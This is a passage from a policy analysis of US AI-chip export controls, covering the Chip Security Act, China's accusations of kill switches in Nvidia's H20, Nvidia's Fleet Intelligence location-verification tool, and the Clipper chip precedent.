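Some of the suspicion about a later step came from the plans of Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. In early May 2025, just before the bill appeared, Reuters reported that he was planning legislation under which regulators would track chips to confirm that they were where their export licences allowed, and would prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up.

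The second aim would need an operating licence, because a chip cannot read an ordinary export licence. So Foster was describing a kill switch, although he intended it for smuggled chips.

The bill that Foster co-sponsored a few days later required only location tracking. But its second stage, which included a study of ways to modify smuggled chips, left room for the rest of his plan. Anyone who read both the Reuters report and the bill in May 2025 had good reason to expect that location checks might lead to licences, because Foster had announced that aim and the bill contained a way to reach it without another vote.

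The later versions made that route less direct, and in November 2026 it emerged that Foster was planning another bill, which would require chips to have licences to operate. Supporters of the Chip Security Act are right to take this as evidence that their bill does not require licences, since Foster would otherwise not need a new one, but critics are also right to see it as evidence that at least one sponsor regards location checks as a beginning.

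How much the Chip Security Act would help Foster's next bill depends on how the Commerce Department implements it. If the department chose to check location by timing chips' replies to a server, exported chips would need firmware that answers the server's challenges, and the department could keep a register linking each chip to its user. To turn this into a geofence, a manufacturer would only need to add an instruction that stops the chip after a failed check. If the department relied on audits and certificates, much less of this system would exist. Operating licences do not need location checks in either case. Petrie's firmware design suggests that engineers could try such licences on existing chips fairly quickly, so the main obstacle is political. The White House's opposition to the present bill suggests that this obstacle is large.

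Critics who accept location checks but fear what might follow could ask Congress to turn the clause into a real ban. This would stop a Secretary from using the Chip Security Act to require a kill switch. Foster could still propose licences, because a later law can override an earlier one, but he would have to win a separate vote for them.

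## China's questions about Nvidia's H20 chip

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials and state media began citing American plans for chip tracking as a reason to distrust chips that Nvidia was already selling. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The Trump administration had blocked sales of the chip in April and allowed them again only about two weeks before the summons, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025).

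Nvidia had a lot to lose in China, where it had sales of $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its total, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Asia Times, citing a Reuters report from two days before the summons, said Nvidia had just ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion.

### The summons

In its one-paragraph statement, translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". It ordered Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. The agency did not name the lawmakers or the experts, describe a test, or identify a suspicious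 circuit or piece of software.

The remark about experts does not amount to a claim that the H20 can be shut down remotely, because a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. The order to Nvidia comes much closer to such a claim, because it treats the backdoors as a fact for the company to explain. Some news reports removed the ambiguity. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) described the technologies as "built into the chip". In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier quoted a report in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking". The state news agency Xinhua was more cautious in its English version, which appeared in Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) and said that Nvidia's chips "have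 been alleged" to pose serious risks.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. According to Geopolitechs, the maximum fine for a company that fails to deal with security flaws is 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, which is trivial compared with a $3.6 billion order. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the CAC took 51 days to review and fail the American memory-chip maker Micron. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of using them.

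### Possible, proposed or present

The accusations against the H20 combine three claims: that a chip like it could contain a tracker or a kill switch, that Americans have proposed such features, and that the H20 has them. There is good evidence for the first two.

Americans had proposed both tracking and shutdown features for chips. The Chip Security Act would have required location checks, and a week before the summons the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), a talk published in May, US Representative Bill Foster proposed location-proving circuits and time-limited licences. A chip that stops working when its licence expires has a kill switch, so the Chinese agency could have cited Foster on shutdown as well as tracking.

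The most likely source for the remark about American experts is Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster told Reuters in May that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts agreed. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, placed his remark directly after the CAC's sentence about experts, although the CAC had not mentioned him.

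The Reuters article supports what the CAC said about tracking but not what it said about shutdown. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technologically more complex than checking their location, but he was still preparing to ask chipmakers how they would do it. The CAC could have found some support in Petrie's 2024 firmware paper, which estimated that a trial version of chip licensing would take three months, though nobody had yet built one.

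No public technical evidence of a kill switch in the H20 is known. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted the lack of evidence at the time, and Nvidia denied on the day of the summons that its chips had backdoors. Convincing evidence might be an unexplained circuit found in a scan, firmware that waited for a stop command, or a recorded message that made a chip shut down. Chinese laboratories could look for all of these, since Chinese companies owned H20s.

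Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, has warned that someone could implant malicious code while a chip is being made, packaged or tested, and that buyers would struggle to find it. His warning applies to any imported chip, so it gives no particular reason to suspect the H20.

The American proposals are weak evidence against the accusation. If Washington could already find and disable Nvidia's chips, it would not have needed a new law to trace smuggled ones, and it could have switched off many of the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI believes are working in China. However, a government might save a secret switch for a war.

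### "Nvidia, how can I trust you?"

The day after the summons, newspapers around the world reported that *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, had attacked Nvidia in a commentary. According to InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*, *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs" to win back Chinese users. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* quoted it as also demanding that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, act on what he had said.

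The China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, traced the commentary to the newspaper's commentary account on WeChat, a messaging app. It never appeared in the newspaper itself. A young editor, Meng Fanzhe, wrote it, made a video version, and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". He did not use the formal title "*People's Daily* commentator", which writers use when they set out the leadership's agreed views. David Bandurski, the project's director, calls the post an "attack-dog tactic" designed to spread on social media. An official outlet was still putting pressure on Nvidia, but foreign readers who took the post for a statement by China's leaders gave it too much weight.

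Nvidia could hardly have met the demand for proof. Even if it had shown Chinese officials the complete design of the H20, they would still have had to check that the chips in their data centres matched it. They could have compared the design with scans of randomly chosen chips, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for their own hardware. But Nvidia would have had to give the Chinese government some of its most valuable trade secrets, and scanning a few chips would not have ruled out modifications to others.

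### Yuyuan Tantian's case against the H20

The most detailed Chinese argument came on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account that Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) described as affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Its *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) names American sources, which the CAC did not, and relies mainly on Foster and the January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

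The article first explains how someone could build a remote shutdown into the H20. A hidden circuit in the part of the chip that manages power could cut the supply or make the voltage unstable once the chip reached a set temperature or number of hours. Alternatively, the firmware that starts the chip could check its location or authorisation and halt the startup if the check failed. An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program its chips, could carry an instruction to activate the backdoor. An expert from the Chinese security company Qianxin told the account that a hardware backdoor would be fairly easy but expensive to add during production, and that a software one would be more flexible.

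These methods are technically plausible, but the article offers no evidence that Nvidia used any of them. One of its examples, a chip that shuts down automatically after 500 hours of use, would work poorly as a secret weapon. 500 hours is about three weeks of continuous use, so Chinese customers who bought H20s before the April ban would have discovered the timer long before August. Nobody could control the timer after the sale either, so the chips would stop on schedule regardless of what was happening between China and the United States.

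The account says that Foster wanted both tracking and remote shutdown, which matches the plan he had described to Reuters. But it wrongly says that he had led the introduction of a bill ordering chip companies to install "backdoors". Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill, Foster was one of its co-sponsors, and its only immediate technical requirement was a location check. The account also says that Foster called the technology for both aims mature, but he had said so only about tracking.

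The account's list of what on-chip governance could do is more accurate. It includes licences that the issuer can refuse to renew, location checks using landmark servers, records of how owners use their chips, and limits on connecting chips into supercomputers. Researchers had proposed all of these, and the account correctly explains that a chip becomes unusable when its owner cannot renew the licence. But it says that "the U.S." had designed the system, when the CNAS report was a think tank's recommendations to the American government.

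The account also makes the CNAS proposals look closer to completion than they were. It describes Nvidia's chips as already having most of the necessary functions, some of them not yet activated, so a reader might think the system only needed to be switched on. CNAS did say that leading firms, including Nvidia, sold chips with many of the features needed. But it also said that existing AI chips had only some components of its proposed design, and that firms would have to add others and make them much harder to defeat. The account omits this qualification and CNAS's statement that its system would need no secret monitoring or insecure back doors.

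The account also obscured the more defensible Chinese complaint by calling everything CNAS proposed a "backdoor". A Chinese company would have good reason to refuse a chip that needed an operating licence, even if Nvidia announced the requirement. But an announced requirement would not support the claim that Nvidia had secretly put something in the H20.

The account's final argument draws on CNAS's suggestion that Washington might reward chip companies by relaxing export rules for "lower-risk customers in China". Yuyuan Tantian reports this accurately, then says it makes the approval of H20 sales look suspicious, implying that Nvidia earned the approval by installing a backdoor. No known evidence supports this, and the approval has simpler explanations. CPO Magazine attributes it to Huang's personal lobbying, and Asia Times describes it as part of a deal in which China resumed exports of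 rare-earth minerals. Nvidia had also developed the H20 in response to the October 2023 rules, before CNAS published its report.

### CGTN's "remote kill switch"

Later in August, CGTN wrote in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* that the Chip Security Act "also includes provisions for a remote kill switch". The official U.S. Congress text was still the May 2025 bill, which contains no such provision and doesn't mention remote control. Its closest passage requires the study that could have led to a compulsory kill switch.

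A Chinese reader of the full text could still find reasons to worry. The bill required the officials conducting the study to look for mechanisms that would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Commerce Secretary considered appropriate. Such objectives go well beyond catching smugglers and could include pressuring a foreign government during a dispute. The officials also had to examine whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat, so the bill's sponsors had at least considered the security objection.

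The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, shared CGTN's reading. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, it wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. It reached that conclusion too quickly, but it first quoted the passage about the study, so readers could judge for themselves.

CGTN also wrote that mechanisms like those the bill would require had "reportedly already been found" in some American exports, citing a Reuters report of tracking devices in products from Dell and Super Micro. Those were separate devices that someone had added to the equipment, so they are not evidence of what an Nvidia chip can do. Finding a tracker also would not show that anyone could switch the chip off.

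In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for the same broadcaster, Durdu (2025) made better use of the trackers, arguing that they showed how authorities could follow shipments without building surveillance into chips. But Durdu also wrote, without giving a source, that "U.S. intelligence insights" suggested American chips might already have features for "license locking" and "usage monitoring". These are the first and third items on a list that Yuyuan Tantian had published five days earlier, based on think-tank proposals. If Durdu drew on that list, the commentary presented American policy recommendations as American intelligence about existing products.

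### Why Beijing acted

Chinese officials presented the summons as a matter of security, and some of their conduct fits that explanation. Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had warned that foreign manufacturers might be able to control chips and devices through backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese-made chips. Geopolitechs considered the American plans for location checks the main reason the CAC got involved and what set this case apart from earlier ones.

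According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), Chinese authorities then sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of the H20, with particularly strong guidance against using it for government or national-security work. A kill switch would do the most damage in those uses. A government can hold such fears without having published proof. The United States had acted against the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of similar concerns about backdoors in its equipment.

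The timing suggests that Beijing may also have wanted leverage in trade negotiations. The summons came days after American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm (Chen, *For Nvidia*, 2025). During talks in September, Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law. That case concerned the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company (Chan, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*, 2025).

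Casting doubt on the H20 could have helped China's negotiators by making the American concession look less valuable. China's commerce ministry denied that China had asked for the chip. Chen Kai, a writer in Fujian quoted by Asia Times, said the Trump administration had expected gratitude and easy access to rare earths, not a security investigation. But the dates alone are weak evidence of a link to the negotiations, because there were so many talks in 2025 that almost any decision about Nvidia would have fallen close to one.

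Others saw an effort to help Chinese chipmakers. The American officials Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick had given Beijing a reason to want fewer H20s in China by saying publicly that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth there. Wang Xinxi, a technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, but that Chinese companies still bought Nvidia's chip for its higher bandwidth and its support for CUDA. If he was right, a security scare might persuade them to switch to Chinese chips even though they would have to change their software.

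Yuyuan Tantian's article also supports this explanation, because much of its case against buying the H20 would hold even if Nvidia could prove that the chip had no backdoors. Yuyuan Tantian objects that the H20 has only about a fifth of the H100's computing power, and calculates that it performs 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below the Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5.

A government could act from all three motives at once, and a security warning serves the other two whether or not it is sincere. Security best explains the strongest guidance, which was against government use. The pressure on commercial buyers is harder to interpret. Durdu mentions that the authorities summoned ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain their reliance on the H20. Security could explain this, since a shutdown of their data centres would hurt China, but these companies were also the customers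 Huawei most needed.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H200 offers a partial test of these explanations because it is much more powerful than the H20 but belongs to the same generation of Nvidia chips. A backdoor common to Nvidia's designs would probably affect both. On 13 January 2026 the American government formally replaced its presumption against H200 sales to China with case-by-case decisions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Applicants had to certify, among other things, that the exports would not materially delay orders from American customers.

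One might have expected the new policy to increase Chinese suspicion, because it required a testing facility based in the United States to examine the chips before export. CNAS (2026) saw this as an independent way to confirm that the chips' capabilities matched the licence application. For China, it meant that an American laboratory would handle the chips just before delivery, and Zhou had warned that testing was one of the stages at which someone could tamper with a chip.

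In mid-July the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then Beijing was reportedly preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry while remaining focused on technological self-sufficiency.

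The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that Hong Kong, where these chips were supposed to remain, could not supply enough power for them.

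Beijing let two of China's most important AI companies take deliveries, which is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that Washington could switch off any Nvidia chip. Its decisions are consistent with wanting some foreign chips to relieve a shortage without letting Chinese companies depend on them. Beijing might have restricted imports to reduce the damage from a possible shutdown or to keep customers for Huawei, and the limits would look much the same in either case.

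Beijing also denounced the 2026 plan to attach the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. If the Act passes and the Commerce Department chooses to verify chips' locations through timed replies rather than audits, Nvidia may have to build location checks into the chips it lawfully sells to China. The CAC's suspicion about tracking would then be correct for those chips, though the checks would be public and could not shut the chips down.

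## Nvidia's statement against kill switches and its own tracking software

In early August 2025, days after Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement in English and Chinese by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Its central claim is that Nvidia's processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber was responding both to Beijing, which suspected that the H20 already had them, and to people in Washington who wanted to require them. Four months later Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could show which country a chip was in. In November 2026 it announced that some customers would have to use the software.

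### Reber's argument

Reber starts by listing machines that contain Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the family of processors that includes its AI chips. The list runs from MRI scanners and air-traffic radar to casino machines. It makes a shutdown sound frightening, but the main proposals would not have applied to many of these machines. CNAS wanted its security module on data-centre chips, and Sastry and colleagues recommended exempting consumer hardware.

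Reber's main technical objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. If one signed command can stop every chip, anyone who steals the signing key can stop every chip. He contrasts this with "defense in depth", in which several layers of protection prevent any one flaw from shutting down a system.

This is a strong argument against a remote shutdown command, but an operating licence has a different weakness. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could create new licences, which would keep chips running. To stop chips, an attacker would have to prevent owners from renewing their licences until the old ones expired. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on evenly spread dates, an attack that blocked renewals for five days would stop about a sixth of the chips, though owners with a spare licence would be unaffected. The issuer is still a single point of failure, but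 owners and engineers would have some time to respond.

Reber also argues that built-in switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". He cites the Clipper chip, the American government's encryption device of the 1990s, as a precedent. He writes that when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, governments and companies worked together to remove the danger. A government that required a kill switch would be asking companies to add the kind of weakness they normally fix. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument, since it was trying to keep its Chinese customers, but foreign buyers could share the worry regardless of its motives.

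Finally, Reber rejects a comparison some people had made between a GPU kill switch and the phone features that let owners find a lost phone or erase it remotely. Those features are optional software that the user controls, he says, whereas a hardwired switch is permanent and beyond the user's control. He likens the switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Reber's contrast combines three differences: software or hardware, optional or compulsory, and controlled by the user or by someone else. These do not always go together. Petrie's 2024 licence would be software, delivered as a firmware update, but the owner could not turn it off. A tamper-evident seal is hardware, but nobody can use it to stop a chip. The driver's problem in Reber's example is that the dealer can apply the brake, which would be just as bad if the dealer did it through software.

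Nvidia has itself limited what customers can do with their hardware. In 2021, it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some products, and the restriction was not optional for buyers. It was much milder than a kill switch, because the processors still did other work.

### Which proposals fit the description

According to Reber, "some pundits and policymakers" want controls that can remotely disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". He does not identify these people or mention the Chip Security Act, location verification, smuggling or exports. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) described the statement as being about exported chips, which was a sensible inference from the timing.

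The bill then before Congress would have required a location check, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported in May. A location check cannot disable a chip, so Reber's description does not fit the bill's first stage. It could fit the second stage, which might have led to mandatory changes in how smuggled chips worked.

Whether it fits the other proposals depends on what he meant by "knowledge and consent". Researchers and lawmakers had published their ideas, so buyers could have known that a chip had such a feature, but they might still get no warning before someone used it to stop the chip. Consent is also uncertain. A company that buys a chip with a published licence requirement accepts that requirement as a term of the sale, but it would have little choice if every advanced American chip had the same one.

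The table applies the three of the five questions that bear on his wording.

| Proposal or accusation | Can it stop or slow the chip? | Is it disclosed? | Can the owner refuse it? | Does it fit Reber's description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check in the May 2025 bill | No | Yes | No | No |
| Later mechanisms under the same bill | Possibly | Probably, through public rules | Probably not | Possibly, on consent |
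| Operating licence (CNAS and RAND) | Yes | Yes | No | On consent, but not on knowledge |
| Geofence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | On consent, but not on knowledge |
| FlexHEG used only for verification | No | Yes | Depends on the rules | No |
| Secret backdoor in the H20, as Yuyuan Tantian described it | Yes | No | No | Completely |

Only a hidden backdoor fully matches Reber's description, and nobody in the American debate had proposed one. Reber may have had the Chinese accusation in mind, since he adds that some people suspect kill switches "might already exist". Among policymakers' proposals, Foster's plan to stop unlicensed chips from booting up came closest, but it was public, and Reuters had reported it in May.

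Reber was therefore right that some Americans wanted to be able to disable chips, but wrong if he meant that they wanted to do it secretly. He did not mention location checks, so Nvidia was still free to build a location check of its own.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures

On 10 December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. An early version of the story, published in The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, relied on people familiar with the matter. By the time The Star published a version under the same title (2025), Nvidia had confirmed the capability. The company had been demonstrating it privately in the preceding months.

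In its own post that month, Nvidia presented the software as a way to keep data centres running, by finding overheated or failing processors and saving power, and did not mention smuggling. It repeated the August denial with an addition, writing that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". An Nvidia product page called a similar service GPU Health, but the company settled on the name Fleet Intelligence and made the tool generally available in May 2026.

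It works in four steps:

1. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that the customer creates the enrolment token and can revoke it.
2. The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, speed, memory and errors, and how busy it is. It also records the server's network use and software versions. According to the agent's documentation from Nvidia (2026), it can send this information to a remote service or save it in local files.
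3. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware, which the GPU signs with credentials stored on the device.
4. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with the values it expects for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

The agent only reads information, so nobody could use it in its current form to stop a chip. Nvidia says the agent cannot change how a GPU is configured or operates, and has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

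Fleet Intelligence collects much more data than a location check needs. If thousands of connected GPUs stayed fully busy for weeks, for instance, Nvidia could suspect a large training run, although the software does not read the model or its training data. A cloud company might also dislike showing its main supplier how much of its equipment was idle.

### What it proves about location

Passing the daily check proves that a genuine Nvidia GPU replied and that its firmware is what Nvidia expects. This would help detect the kind of deception alleged in the Super Micro case, because a dummy server with a copied serial number cannot sign anything. The check does not show where the GPU is, since a chip in Shenzhen can sign a measurement just as well as one in Singapore.

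Customers sort their machines into "compute zones", which can be data centres, states or countries. According to the user guide, a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer chooses a zone, so the dashboard label shows where the customer says the machine is. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that the system also infers a chip's country or region, independently of that label, from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

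That method locates a chip precisely only if a server is nearby. Malaysia is more than 13,000 km from California, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 130 milliseconds to make the round trip. A reply that reached a Californian server after 130 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 13,000 km, a range that includes all of China. A server in Singapore could locate a chip in Malaysia far more precisely.

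Evertiq adds that the system requires no change to the chip and no satellite receiver, which supports Nvidia's claim that it has no "hardware tracking technology". However, the software depends on security functions built into the GPU to confirm which chip has replied, so the claim is easy to misread as meaning that the hardware plays no part.

In its May 2026 announcement, Nvidia said that attestation in Fleet Intelligence worked only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can monitor the earlier Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but cannot confirm those chips' identity in the same way. The limitation seems to be in the service rather than the hardware, since the H100 can already produce attestations for other purposes.

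Customers could at first decline the software, which Nvidia called opt-in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said it might deter smuggling but had "a catch". A smuggler would not install it. Honest customers might install it because it was free and could find faulty machines, but their reports would reveal little about the chips Washington was looking for.

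### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more positive in private about the bill's safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the magazine's report of 12 November 2026, he described the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" but said its representatives had never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to comment or confirm his account.

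This is one politician's recollection, and it helps his bill. But it is plausible, because Nvidia had confirmed almost a year earlier that it had built a way to identify which country a chip is in. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Semiconductor Industry Association had meanwhile called tracking "potentially infeasible".

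The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a company can know how to build a tool for its own customers and still doubt that a government could require one everywhere by a fixed date. But if Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade association express a doubt about feasibility that Nvidia's own representatives did not share. Foster says he did not ask the representatives why the company was not adopting the safeguards voluntarily.

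Nvidia was also reluctant to publicly connect its software with smuggling. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent it, the company did not answer directly. It replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", a "drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already had. Epoch AI, however, estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Even at the low end of its range, the share would be nearly a fifth if the rest of China's supply were unchanged.

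The safeguards in the bill were ways to find chips, so none of this shows that Nvidia privately accepted a kill switch. A better test of whether Nvidia still believes its chips "should not" have kill switches would be its attitude to Foster's planned licensing bill, under which a GPU could not connect until someone had verified its licence.

### The requirement of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool would let these providers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

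The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs in a substantial trial, but Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands in its own DGX Cloud.

A compulsory tool is more useful to investigators than a voluntary one because a company has to account for any chip that doesn't report. If Nvidia's records show that a cloud company bought 1,000 GPUs and only 940 report, an inspector can ask about the other 60, which may be broken or waiting for installation. Under the voluntary scheme, those 60 might not report because a customer didn't want the software.

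The requirement does not cover foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, or American cloud companies with data centres abroad. It also cannot detect a Chinese developer who rents a chip over the internet. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at its hearing on 3 December that developers in China were reportedly using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand in this way (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Fleet Intelligence could correctly place such a chip in Malaysia without revealing who was using it. The Commerce Department had issued separate rules on remote access earlier in November, and Nvidia said it would apply them worldwide.

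Customers may accept tracking if it helps them get chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller whose Asian hub is in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new rules, which require licences for exports to Malaysia and four other countries, would delay honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if a promise to use it helped those customers get approval.

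His answer partly supports CNAS's original idea that hardware verification could be traded for easier access to markets. It also shows why calling consent to tracking voluntary can be misleading, because a Malaysian cloud company that needs American chips may sincerely prefer tracking to having no chips, while an American competitor can buy the same chips without the requirement.

### Huang's testimony to the Senate

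Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took smuggling much more seriously at the hearing than his company had in October. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him over earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. He denied lying and said he had believed that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, was not diverting chips.

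American authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling, and the company says the reports about it lack verifiable evidence. Huang told the committee that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections at which it seemed that staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Signed replies from the GPUs would have helped inspectors check whether the expected chips were responding from the right place and concentrate on any that did not respond.

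Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He also said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together.

The tool can fairly be said to "detect" smuggling, but it cannot disable missing chips. It can prevent smuggling only indirectly, if the risk of discovery deters buyers or if Nvidia stops supplying a customer whose chips have disappeared. Huang's explanation of the tool's purpose is also new, although the published design has changed far less. A year earlier, Nvidia had introduced the same kind of monitoring as a way to keep GPUs healthy, without mentioning smuggling.

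### Has Nvidia contradicted itself?

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the November measures are a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. That view is right about the company's politics, since Nvidia now supports legislation to strengthen the rules on remote access and has offered to help Congress and the administration fight smuggling.

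The requirement does not contradict what Reber said about Nvidia's chips. Fleet Intelligence is not a kill switch, because nobody can use it to stop a GPU. It is not a backdoor either, because Nvidia has announced it, customers install it themselves, and anyone can read the agent's code. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts Reuters consulted thought location verification was possible without compromising a chip's security. If they are right, Reber's warning about new vulnerabilities does not rule out such verification.

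The new policy conflicts more directly with his account of acceptable software. He defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" and tools that work with the user's "knowledge and consent". Foreign neoclouds will know about Fleet Intelligence, but it is no longer optional for them. Of the five questions, only the answer to whether the owner can refuse has changed. A neocloud may still be able to delete the agent, but doing so would break Nvidia's requirement.

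Nvidia could reply that customers consent when they agree to its conditions of sale. But a supporter of operating licences could say the same about a buyer who accepts a chip with a published licence requirement. Nvidia would then have to argue that licences create a power to stop the chip, which someone might abuse. Those are the stronger parts of Reber's argument, and they do not apply to a read-only tracking tool.

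### AMD and Intel

Neither of Nvidia's main American rivals appears to have published a comparable position on kill switches or compulsory location tracking. Intel On Demand shows that Intel is willing to control some processor functions after a sale, but it does not show that Intel would accept a licence that lets a government stop the whole processor.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's opposition to the Chip Security Act does not reliably show what any one chipmaker believes, given Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia. AMD and Intel may also have less reason to speak while Nvidia is the company under investigation. For now, a foreign cloud company that objects to Fleet Intelligence could try to buy AMD's chips instead. The Chip Security Act would limit that option because its requirements would apply to covered chips from every manufacturer.

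## The Clipper chip comparison and the objections of security and civil-liberties groups

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device meant to protect telephone calls from everyone except investigators, who could obtain a copy of the key. People who disagree about AI chips now cite it against one another. CNAS used it in December 2024 as an example of a badly designed hardware mechanism, and Nvidia used it in August 2025 to argue against kill switches. Within a week, Chinese state media were using Nvidia's example against the United States. The comparison is apt in some respects, but several people who make it misunderstand what went wrong with Clipper.

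### A telephone with a government key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls well enough to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then starting his career as a security researcher at the company, recounts the government's response in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an encryption system that gave investigators access. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it and agreed to buy many of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original devices.

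The government also had leverage over other manufacturers. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a special licence to export it, but they would be free to export products that used Clipper. CNAS has proposed a similar incentive for AI chips.

Clipper relied on "key escrow", in which someone other than the user stores a copy of a key. It worked like this:

1. Two telephones agreed on a temporary 80-bit "session key" for the call.
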